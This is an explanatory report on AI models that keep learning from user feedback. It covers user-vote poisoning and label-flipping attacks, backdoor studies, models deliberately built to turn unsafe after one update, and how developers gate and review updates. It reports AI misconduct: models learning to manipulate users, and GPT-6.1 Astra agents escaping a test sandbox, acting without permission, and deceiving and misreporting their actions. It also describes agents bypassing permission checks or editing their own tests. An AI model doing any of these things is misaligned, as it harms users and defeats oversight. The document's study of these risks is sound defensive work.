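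In the paper's example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who wants more. The first one he sees gives a reward of −100, and each later one gives +100. The total is zero after two steps and 100 after three. Over any period longer than two steps, a system that maximises real-time reward will therefore convert Bob and keep him converted, and his later approval will be sincere.

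Using Bob's initial preferences prevents this if the system learned them before he became a believer. If he already was one, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories permanently, even though he would lose interest if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A frozen reward model resembles the second total, while a reward continually updated from current reactions resembles the first. Both can fail, so choosing between freezing and updating doesn't settle whose preferences the system should serve.

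Whether such influence is acceptable can't be settled by the mathematics either, because the numbers in Bob's example would also fit a man who dreads exercise until a friend talks him into it and then loves it. Few people would object to that influence. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that allow for changing preferences. Each either rewarded undesirable influence or was so cautious that the best action in many situations was to do nothing.

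How much this matters for a chatbot depends on how far into the future its training counts rewards. A model rewarded for one answer at a time gets no extra reward for making its user easier to please next month. Carroll and colleagues regard short horizons as a useful but imperfect protection, because they can create other incentives to influence people. An assistant rewarded for its user's satisfaction over a year would resemble Bob's case much more than Cursor Tab does, because Cursor Tab earns its reward almost at once.

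### What conversations can teach

The case for learning from users is strongest when they explain what was wrong. Jin and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite answers using the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. They also gave it a summary of each user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations. An AI judge compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The model's win rate rose from 32.5 per cent to 52.0 per cent, and to 54.9 per cent when it could also use the summary while answering. Ten human judges preferred its answers to those of the model without this training 72.6 per cent of the time.

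Much of this gain didn't depend on what users had said. When the model rewrote the same answers without seeing the complaint, training still raised the win rate to 46.3 per cent. The users' comments added about six points. The gain also depended on filtering, mainly by a separate reward model that removed rewrites it scored below the original. Without the filter, the gain shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Users made useful suggestions, but something other than their reactions had to judge which ones improved the answer.

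Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results from the same source. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to users' requests and trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate those answers. The table shows the results with WildChat data on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short tasks, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. Higher scores are better.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
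|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Reward praised answers, penalise criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that also use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on the short tasks but poor results on the harder requests, where both models did better by imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers to random questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow precise instructions less closely.

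*Different Feedback, Different Updates* tries to separate complaints that hold only for one request from those that apply more widely. A language model splits each follow-up message into parts and compares each part with the original request. Some parts, such as a factual correction, state something that every valid answer needs. Others, such as a wish for an analogy from cooking, favour one valid answer over another. The rest, including requests for something unrelated, give no reliable lesson. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B put 19 per cent of the parts in the first group, 43 per cent in the second and 38 per cent in the third. Training a model's default behaviour on all the parts would therefore mostly teach it lessons that don't apply in general.

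The method uses two small sets of add-on weights. One learns to make necessary corrections by default. The other takes each finished answer and either triggers an optional refinement or leaves the answer alone. On a 14-billion-weight Ministral model, training on real feedback raised the score on a test of instruction following from about 66 to 70 per cent and barely changed the score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. When the researchers left out the examples that taught the second set to leave good answers alone, the instruction-following score fell to 58 per cent, lower than with no training.

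The study also gives reason for caution about experiments with simulated users. An AI annotator judged whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, well founded, specific and possible to act on. Simulated feedback met all four conditions in 97 per cent of tasks, but real feedback did so in only 50 per cent. A developer relying on real conversations will therefore probably save less labelling than Asghari and colleagues did in simulation.

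### The choice of signal and the speed of updates

Releasing fixed versions did not protect developers from misleading signals. Han and colleagues trained on stored reactions and gave users finished versions, but the model still learned to say goodbye. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was also released as a fixed version. In the simulations, manipulation developed over repeated rounds of collecting ratings and retraining, and a company could spread those rounds over months as easily as days. Cursor updated its models every few hours, using signals more closely tied to whether the work was useful, and got modest improvements along with faults its staff could correct. The choice of signal seems to matter more than the speed of updating.

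Update speed matters when harm takes time to appear. Someone might give a thumbs-up to a message that Claude drafted, send it and regret sending it a week later. By then, a model updated every few hours would already have learned from the thumbs-up. With a new version every five weeks, as at Meta, there could still be time to weigh the regret against the thumbs-up before the next release.

A slower schedule helps only if someone collects the later judgement, and users have little reason to return to an old conversation and change their vote. Han and colleagues propose training on long-term signals such as trust and continued use, but warn that continued use is hard to predict from particular replies. Continued use can also reflect dependence as much as benefit. Sharma and colleagues suggest interviewing users and having assistants check in with them periodically, which could tell developers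 about regrets that the votes don't record.

Users' reactions are unreliable, which is a good reason not to reward hearts and thumbs directly, whether a company updates its model daily or twice a year. It is a weaker reason to keep the weights fixed. When a correction can be checked soon after the user makes it, as with code that has to run, waiting months for the next version does little to make the feedback more reliable.

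## Can users poison a model that learns from them?

Some people who vote on a chatbot's answers may want to make the chatbot worse. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines poisoning as altering training data or its labels to plant a weakness in the model. In user feedback, the labels are votes and comparisons. Users who send a heart to say goodbye also give misleading feedback, but poisoners do it deliberately.

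How much harm an attacker can do depends on what they control. An insider with access to the stored training data can write the question, the answer and the verdict. A paid rater usually judges answers that a model wrote, so they can only give the wrong verdict, which researchers call flipping a label. An ordinary user chooses the question and the vote, but the model writes the answer and the company decides whether to train on it. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden flaws and loyalties in AI models, warns that users could still gradually shift a model's behaviour by repeatedly drawing out biased answers and giving them a thumbs-up.

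### What happened to Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some praising Hitler or abusing feminists, and Microsoft took it offline. CNN (2016) described Tay as one central program that picked up new language from the people who talked to it, which is why it became the standard warning about chatbots that learn from the public.

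The public record supports that lesson only in part. Many of the worst tweets appeared because users told Tay to "repeat after me" and it posted whatever came next. Outsiders don't know whether Microsoft built in this ability or Tay acquired it. A frozen model can also repeat what a user writes, and repetition counts as learning only if it changes what the program later tells other people. Tay also wrote offensive replies of its own, including a denial of the Holocaust, but outsiders don't know whether those came from that day's conversations or from text Tay had learned before its launch.

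Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a "specific vulnerability" but, as The Next Web (2016) reported, did not explain what it was. The company had prepared filters and tested Tay with a small group of users. By then, its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident. Tay is good evidence that hostile users can find a public chatbot within hours and that a test with friendly users may not prepare it for them, but it is weak evidence about whether hostile users can change a model's weights.

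### An attack using only prompts and votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested the question about weights directly. They used open models with 7 billion weights. In the main experiments, they trained on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 (10 per cent) were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary ratings. The training method used individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes instead of comparisons between answers.

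The researchers first measured an upper bound by letting an attacker with insider access put a question, a false answer and an upvote straight into the training data. Afterwards, the model chose the false statement in 97 per cent of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93 per cent of open-ended answers. Its score on a general test of knowledge hardly changed, falling from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. Preference training can therefore change what a model presents as fact, as well as its tone.

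To attack the model, an ordinary user has to get it to write the false text itself. The user makes requests that sometimes lead the model to give a false answer, and upvotes that answer when it appears. If the attack works, the model is later more likely to give that answer when other people ask about the subject normally.

With 200 such examples, the rate at which the model accepted claims about an invented animal in multiple-choice trials rose from 5 per cent to between 51 and 65 per cent, depending on the form of the attack. Each question had two options, so at 51 per cent the model had gone from rejecting the claims to guessing. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 80.7 per cent.

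When the model had no options to choose from, it mostly answered as it had before the poisoning. This was true of both the animal and the news, even when the researchers used up to 5,000 examples and poisoned up to 40 per cent of them. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, false content appeared in 16 per cent of open-ended answers.

Insecure code was the exception. After training on the usual 200 poisoned examples, the model left out a security check in 60 per cent of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already write than to teach it a new fact. This result is awkward for developers because learning from users has worked best in coding tools.

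The researchers assembled the feedback themselves rather than attacking a running service, though they checked separately that models would produce the unwanted text often enough. They repeated the animal experiment with direct preference optimization and call the effects comparable, but they report much lower rates, about 11 per cent on multiple choice and 5 per cent in open-ended answers. Commercial systems may also have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test.

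### Does the number of poisoned votes matter more than their share?

Few attackers could supply a tenth of a large company's feedback. Meta's research chatbot BlenderBot 3 collected 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in about three and a half months, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023). Two hundred poisoned votes would have been about 0.2 per cent of that total, and an attacker would have had to add roughly 10,500 to reach 10 per cent. Han and colleagues used a million examples to train their reward model to predict hearts. Two hundred poisoned examples would be 0.02 per cent of that total, and reaching 10 per cent would take over 111,000.

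Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, so a large provider is less safe than it would be if only the share mattered. When 100 poisoned examples about financial news were mixed with 10,000 clean ones, a share of about 1 per cent, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time. This is probably because the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while honest votes on other subjects push it in unrelated directions and so don't cancel them.

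Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, had found the same pattern in the initial training on text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

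The pattern also held in later training. Souly and colleagues taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the training data included 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

This applies only partly to feedback. Souly's attacker wrote the poisoned text, which a voter can't do. The attacker also chose a trigger that would rarely appear in ordinary text, so little of the clean data taught the model to respond to it differently. A voter can get a similar advantage by choosing an obscure subject. If 200 honest users each vote once on answers about a small company, an attacker who casts 200 votes supplies half the feedback on that subject, even if millions of people vote on other things.

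For behaviour that affects most conversations, such as when the model refuses a request, honest votes counteract dishonest ones, so the share of dishonest votes should matter. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a program to recognise unsafe messages from labels supplied by users. Its error rate rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, and when half were wrong it did no better than chance. A large company's size therefore probably protects its chatbot's general manner much better than its answers on subjects that few people ask about.

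### Choosing which labels to flip

Someone who can see the whole dataset may need very few changes. In the rice example, where the reward model gives the safe answer a 73 per cent chance, a correct label pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.27, while a flipped label pushes them together with a strength of 0.73. Flipping the label therefore changes the push by exactly 1, whatever chance the reward model gives the safe answer.

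*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves a version of this for simplified models. Because the effect of each label flip is fixed, an attacker can work out in advance which flips add up to the desired change. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the smallest number of flips needed to steer a reward model to a chosen target. Adding new poisoned comparisons can be much less efficient, and a proof cited in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) shows that it may require a large number of them.

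Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did something similar with real reward models. They found patterns of activity related to safety inside a reward model and used them to rank about 102,000 comparisons by how strongly each one taught safe behaviour. Flipping a small number of the top-ranked comparisons sharply lowered the safety score of a newly trained reward model but barely affected its score on ordinary chat. Discarding the lowest-ranked comparisons raised the safety score, so a developer can use the same ranking to clean the data. An insider could carry out this attack, but a rater who sees a few hundred comparisons couldn't rank the whole set.

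### How well do the defences work?

Ju and colleagues tested several ways to filter out hostile feedback. Each test used 200 messages from about 20 users, half of whom were trolls. The filters trained a model on part of the data and compared its predictions with the labels in the rest. A filter could then drop the labels that didn't match the predictions, drop every label from a user whose labels failed to match too often, or do both.

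Another filter gave weight to each user's record. It scored a label as

trust = α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's labels)

and dropped labels below a threshold. If α is 0.5, a doubtful label rated 0.4 gets 0.65 when its author averages 0.9, but only 0.3 when its author averages 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would keep the first and drop the second.

The table shows the percentage of messages that the finished program misjudged. The trolls in the third column gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time. Those in the last column submitted only subtle abuse and marked all of it safe.

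| Defence | No trolls | Trolls who mislabel | Trolls who pass off abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 31 | 21 |
| Drop suspicious labels | 5 | 19 | 31 |
| Drop suspicious users | 6 | 23 | 38 |
| Drop both | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| Weight by user's record | 4 | 15 | 30 |
| Perfect removal of bad labels | 4 | 8 | 5 |

Filtering by both the label and the user removed most of the damage from ordinary trolls. All four filters made things worse in the last column. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse, so the filters had nothing to check the trolls' labels against. An attack on an obscure subject could pose the same problem.

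Filtering helped less with real votes. Xu and colleagues classed about 30 per cent of BlenderBot 3's users as hostile or toxic, though much of their feedback seemed genuine. Removing users whose votes looked unreliable raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7 to 82.0 per cent. Training on 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers instead gave 88.8 per cent, and adding the filtered votes to those labels gave 89.2. The test labels also came from annotators, which may favour reward models trained on crowdworkers' judgements, but paid labels still appear to have helped far more than filtering. Despite the hostile users, Meta produced a better successor using a reward model trained on votes, paid labels and safety data. People judged the successor's replies good 94.4 per cent of the time, up from 85.3.

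None of these experiments tested a limit on votes per account. With a limit of five, an attacker who needs 200 votes must run 40 accounts, which is harder, but still not very hard. A limit can also weaken the other filters, because an attacker who casts one vote from each of 200 accounts leaves no record by which to judge any of them.

A company can also have staff inspect feedback before training on it. If 200 examples in a million are poisoned and reviewers read 1,000 at random, they have an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If they read 10,000, the chance is 86 per cent, but they still have to recognise it. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, poisoned models that answer questions about images by making invisible changes to the pictures. The comparisons were all correct, and poisoning 2 per cent of them gave the attack a success rate of up to 98 per cent. Draganov, Dur and colleagues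 (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted behaviours that 11 defences applied to the data failed to remove, even when another model paraphrased every example.

Both attacks require more control over the training data than a voter has. But they suggest that inspecting a batch isn't enough, and Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the trained model as well. A general test may not help, since scores in Hillel's experiments stayed about the same after poisoning.

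### What freezing protects against

Freezing makes an attack slower and harder to adjust. If a model updates every five hours, as Composer does, an attacker can see the effect of some votes on the same day and change the next ones. If the company releases a new version every few months, the attacker has to wait and may never learn whether the votes affected the model. Staff also have time to compare candidates trained with and without a suspicious batch, and to test the one they choose before release. If they discover the attack later, they can go back to the previous version. With a five-hour cycle, if staff discovered an attack after two weeks, it could have begun in any of 67 checkpoints, and restoring the last clean one could lose two weeks of learning.

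But poisoned votes can still enter the next version. Hillel and colleagues assumed a company that stores feedback and retrains from time to time, so their attack applies to frozen models. If a company keeps reusing old comparisons, as Meta did for its AI characters, a poisoned batch would affect every later version until someone removed it.

If a poisoned model is deployed, freezing it preserves the damage until it is replaced. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour in a model with 6.9 billion weights, although the speed varied. A model that keeps learning might therefore lose some of the damage.

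Freezing does not prevent outsiders from influencing training in other ways. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how they can place text on web pages they don't own, where developers may collect it for the initial training. A company would face this risk even if it ignored every user vote.

The main protection is the delay between a vote and its use in training, which doesn't require frozen weights. A company could update its model every few hours and still hold each vote for a week while staff inspected it. However, Cursor's method needs reactions to output from the current weights, and week-old votes would be reactions to older ones. A company that wants to inspect feedback for that long would have to use a training method that tolerates old data, or update the model less often.

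## Why does safety review depend on a fixed model?

Developers and outside experts test a model before release to find out how it will behave, because inspecting the feedback before training on it, as a company worried about poisoning might do, doesn't show this. They ask the model for help with weapons, try to talk it out of its refusals, and give it tools to see what it does with them. The results apply to the weights they tested, and are useful to the public only because users get those same weights.

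The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes this procedure as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. For example, a government institute tests a developer's model and writes a report, and the developer then releases the model or holds it back. Freezing gets little attention, but without it the report would describe a model that no longer existed. With the weights fixed, the findings hold until the next version, which evaluators can also test.

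A model's behavior can change even when its weights are fixed. Developers can change its manner by rewriting the system prompt, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Users may also find better ways to prompt it or connect it to better tools, making it more capable than its tests suggested. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Findings about a frozen model can therefore go out of date, usually because someone has changed how it is used, whereas ordinary use is enough to make findings about a model that learns from its users out of date.

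### How findings expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from users for six months. At release, it refuses to write malware and can give only limited help with known security flaws. Security researchers then discuss such flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting the flaws. Nobody intended this change, and the original test results no longer reflect what CodeBot can do.

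CodeBot's refusals could weaken over the same period. Some users respond to a refusal by explaining that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. A model that learns from users' satisfaction will learn to give way after an objection, because that usually pleases people. Users' reactions can't correct this, because a criminal who lied about being a professional is also satisfied with the answer, and the victims of the malware give no feedback.

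Safety testers tend to ask formal, systematic questions, so CodeBot might also learn to recognize tests and become more cautious when a conversation looks like one. Testing it more often might not help, because if CodeBot also learns from the tests, it may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

These scenarios are invented, but the loss of refusals has some experimental support. Bach and colleagues found that small models became much easier to attack after training on harmless material. Investigating an incident would also be harder, because it would require knowing which of several hundred checkpoints was in service and whether the fault came from the original training or from what the model later learned from users.

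### Two models that give the same answers

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that testers who see only a model's answers cannot tell before release whether it will stay safe as it learns, however thorough their tests are.

Their proof starts with a list of forbidden pairs, each a question and an answer the model must not give, such as a request for help with a bomb and working instructions. They call a model aligned, in a static sense, if it gives none of the forbidden answers. The model is also robust to a set of training data if it still gives none of them after one training step on that data, whatever the size of the step. This is a minimal requirement, since a developer who keeps a model learning will train it for many steps.

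The theorem shows that a model can be aligned in the static sense without being robust, and that no test based only on questions and answers can certify that a model is robust, even if the testers can ask unlimited questions. Both results hold for any list of forbidden pairs and any training data, under mild technical conditions, so the training data can be harmless and unrelated to the forbidden answers.

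The reason is that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers but respond differently to training. A model with only two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it multiplies its input x by the first weight and then by the second, so that its output is

w₁ × w₂ × x

If the weights are 1 and 1, the model returns every input unchanged. The same is true if they are 10 and 0.1, so nobody could tell the two models apart by their outputs.

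Each model is now trained on one example, with input 1 and target 2. The training penalty is half the squared error, ½ × (w₁ × w₂ − 2)², and the step size is 0.1. Both models output 1, which is 1 too low, so the training step increases each weight by 0.1 times the other weight.

| Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 |
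| 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.01 and 1.1 | 11.01 |

The first model moves towards the target, while the second goes far past it. For any two weights whose product is 1, the output after this step is

1.01 + 0.1 × (w₁² + w₂²)

The model's answers before the step depend only on the product of the weights, so they don't show the sum of the weights' squares. Someone who chooses the weights can make that sum as large as they like without changing those answers. If 5 were a forbidden output, weights of about 6.31 and 0.158 would produce it after this one step.

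Bakman and colleagues use the same idea for neural networks. They write one layer as two tables of numbers, W₁ and W₂, applied in succession. They then replace W₁ with A × W₁ and W₂ with W₂ × A⁻¹, where A⁻¹ reverses the effect of A. The changes cancel out, so the network gives the same answers, but A affects how training changes the weights. The researchers show how to choose A so that one training step produces a particular forbidden answer. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers a network can hide this way has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to its number of surplus weights.

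Testers who have the weights can copy the model, train the copy for a step and then question it, which the theorem doesn't rule out. This works well when the developer already has the training data, but data from next month's users doesn't exist at the time of the review.

### Models built to fail after an update

Bakman and colleagues tested whether language models could behave this way by building fragile versions of two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model to answer well with its current weights but badly with the weights it would have after one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers.

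The researchers then took a single step, using either the same examples or other harmless data. The table shows the percentage of replies to AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests, that an automatic safety classifier judged safe.

| Model | Before the step | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly instructions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
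| Llama, fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral, original | 85.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

The fragile Mistral looked safer than the original until one training step on harmless instructions, after which it answered nearly all the harmful requests. Fragile models built for other tests failed in similar ways. One version of Llama answered 55 per cent of trivia questions correctly before the step and 6 per cent afterwards, because it had begun to give false answers. Another had apparently forgotten a set of facts about invented authors, but recovered all of them after the step.

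The effect had limits. Training on school mathematics, which is very different from Alpaca, mostly left the models safe. And when the researchers used steps a tenth as large, they couldn't build a model that passed the tests beforehand and failed them afterwards.

The most important limit is that the researchers built these models to fail. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for behaving badly after its next update, and the original models in the experiment were about as safe after the update as before. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such sudden failures are common in normal training. They think milder ones may occur, for instance after several harmless updates, but leave this open. They show that tests run before an update can't rule out failures after it, but they don't estimate how often those failures occur.

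The fragile language models were also easier to detect than the networks in the theorem, because their answers before the step did not exactly match a normal model's. A wide enough set of questions might have exposed them. But someone who wanted to hide the fault could train the model to pass any published test. The risk seems greatest for a company that downloads weights from a source it doesn't trust and then trains them on its customers' feedback.

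### OpenAI's staged reviews

Large developers now review a model several times. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. Staff first train and test it in sandboxes, closed computing environments with no live internet access. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it to the public. Before a model advances to the next stage, reviewers examine the model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, written arguments backed by evidence that a model is safe enough for its next use. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

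OpenAI strengthened the process after an incident in July 2026. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review just before public release would have come too late to prevent the incident.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, in October as planned (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Astra was better than earlier models at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop early. However, it was worse at staying within the limits users set, and sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside services when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*,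 adds that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done.

The improvement and one of the faults may have been connected. An agent that pushes past obstacles finishes more tasks, but it may treat the need for permission as another obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. A live training loop that rewarded finished work could push a model in the same direction. OpenAI could hold Astra back because the public was not yet using it, and the company had time to study what the model did without permission.

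Outside reviewers are also gaining access to models before they are finished. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire use internal resources that can include checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, and METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A model that learned from the public would need similar outside review for as long as it was in use, because an audit at the start would soon be out of date.

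### When a developer has to test again

Developers usually specify in their safety policies when they will run tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations as a feature these policies share, and gives testing before deployment, during training and after deployment as examples.

For models covered by the EU's AI law, OpenAI promises to reassess a model's risks and update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting those risks no longer holds. This could happen after further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a connection to other products that raises the risk, or a serious incident. OpenAI may also run lighter tests at certain points, such as when it releases an updated model.

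OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if it judges the model similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

These rules suit a company that releases a new version every few weeks or months. A five-hour cycle would produce about 876 checkpoints in six months. If each one counted as an updated model, staff would have to consider lighter tests 876 times. If none did, someone would still have to notice when many small changes had added up to a material one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents a similar difficulty. It requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a highly capable model, but a model could cross the capability threshold after deployment.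 OpenAI was preparing a new version of that framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Laws that allow for learning

European law does not require AI systems to stay frozen. The EU AI Act (2024) defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as software used in hiring, education or credit assessment. Before selling such a system or putting it into service, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

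If every change to the weights counted as a substantial modification, a system that kept learning would need constant reassessment. The EU AI Act therefore makes an exception. As *Recital 128* (2024) explains, changes to how a learning system works or performs are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed at the start. For example, the provider of a program that ranks job applications might plan for it to learn new job titles, and show that its error rates for men and women would stay within set limits. If the program began to favour applicants from particular universities, the exception would probably not apply, because the plan did not include that change.

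Article 15 of the Act also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. If a hiring program recommends mostly men, the company will hire mostly men, and training on their later success may lead the program to recommend more of them. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and address any feedback loops that remain.

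None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them with an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already have their own safety laws. An ordinary chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, but a company that used one to screen job applicants would probably have to follow these rules.

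In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that contain AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The agency reviews this plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

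The planned changes can include those a device makes through continued learning, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its manufacturer might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, test each new version on the same 2,000 scans and release only those that detect at least 95 per cent of the strokes. The plan wouldn't allow the manufacturer to use the program to look for tumours. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory specialists, reported that the guidance also covers version control, so it is still necessary to know which version a hospital is using, even when the device learns.

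Both approaches work best when someone can describe a good change in advance. A stroke detector, for example, should find more strokes and raise fewer false alarms. Shah wanted continuing feedback largely because people's wishes would change in ways nobody could foresee. A plan for a general assistant could therefore specify how the model would learn and what it must never do, but not what it would learn.

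### What an automatic gate catches

Cursor tests each checkpoint before deploying it, and the results apply for as long as that checkpoint is in use. This is a good reply to the argument that safety review needs a model to stay fixed for months. Because the tests come after the training step, they also address much of the problem raised by the Hair-Trigger theorem. If a seemingly harmless update made a model answer requests for bomb instructions, a standard test would probably reveal it before release.

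An automatic gate is weaker against slow decline. A gate might compare each checkpoint with the previous one and reject it if the refusal rate on harmful requests has fallen by more than half a percentage point. If every update lowers the rate by a tenth of a point, all of them pass. After 100 updates, or about three weeks, the rate has fallen by ten percentage points. A gate that compared each checkpoint with the last version reviewed by experts would stop the sixth update.

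Rare faults are hard to detect at this speed. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, and an update doubles the rate. A test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm needs about 18,500 conversations with each version. If an update must pass 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a sound update, 64 per cent of sound updates will fail at least one. A developer who wants updates to continue has to run much larger tests or relax the limits and let more small declines through.

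*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of risks in AI systems that improve themselves, distinguishes testing one update from following a series of them. Following a series can reveal gradual decline, harms that appear only later and faults that return after a repair. The survey also recommends tracing faults into other models. If a company uses a faulty checkpoint's answers to train another model, for example, restoring the first model's old weights won't remove the fault from the second.

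A gate can also approve harmful changes consistently because it measures the wrong thing. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that finishes a task by bypassing a permission check. If the tests measure whether tasks are finished but not whether permissions are respected, they will favour this shortcut in every round. A gate like that would have approved GPT-6.1 Astra. The tests may also cover the wrong kind of violation. An agent might leave the permission check alone but modify the program that tests its work, which the original safety tests would not detect. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o passed review because the release process had no test for flattery.

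Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest testing each update on two sets of requests. One stays the same, so that developers can compare versions, while the other is new and differs from what the model has seen before. They also propose a simple measure of drift between consecutive versions t and t + 1:

D = the probability that gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)

Here x is a request, and g is the type of response, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, an update makes the model answer 12 that it used to refuse and refuse 12 that it used to answer. The overall refusal rate stays the same, but D is 2.4 per cent, and staff have 24 cases to inspect. Some of the changes may be improvements.

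D doesn't measure changes in what an answer says. If one version criticises a bad business plan and the next praises it, both have answered the request, so the change adds nothing to D. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend scoring the content of the answers as well. They also warn against treating passing any single gate as proof of safety.

### Could a model learn within limits?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes four measures for models that keep learning, though it considers none of them fully developed. One would limit how far a model may drift from the version evaluators tested and require a new evaluation if it drifts further. This would address the slow decline that comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one misses, but someone has to decide how to measure drift.

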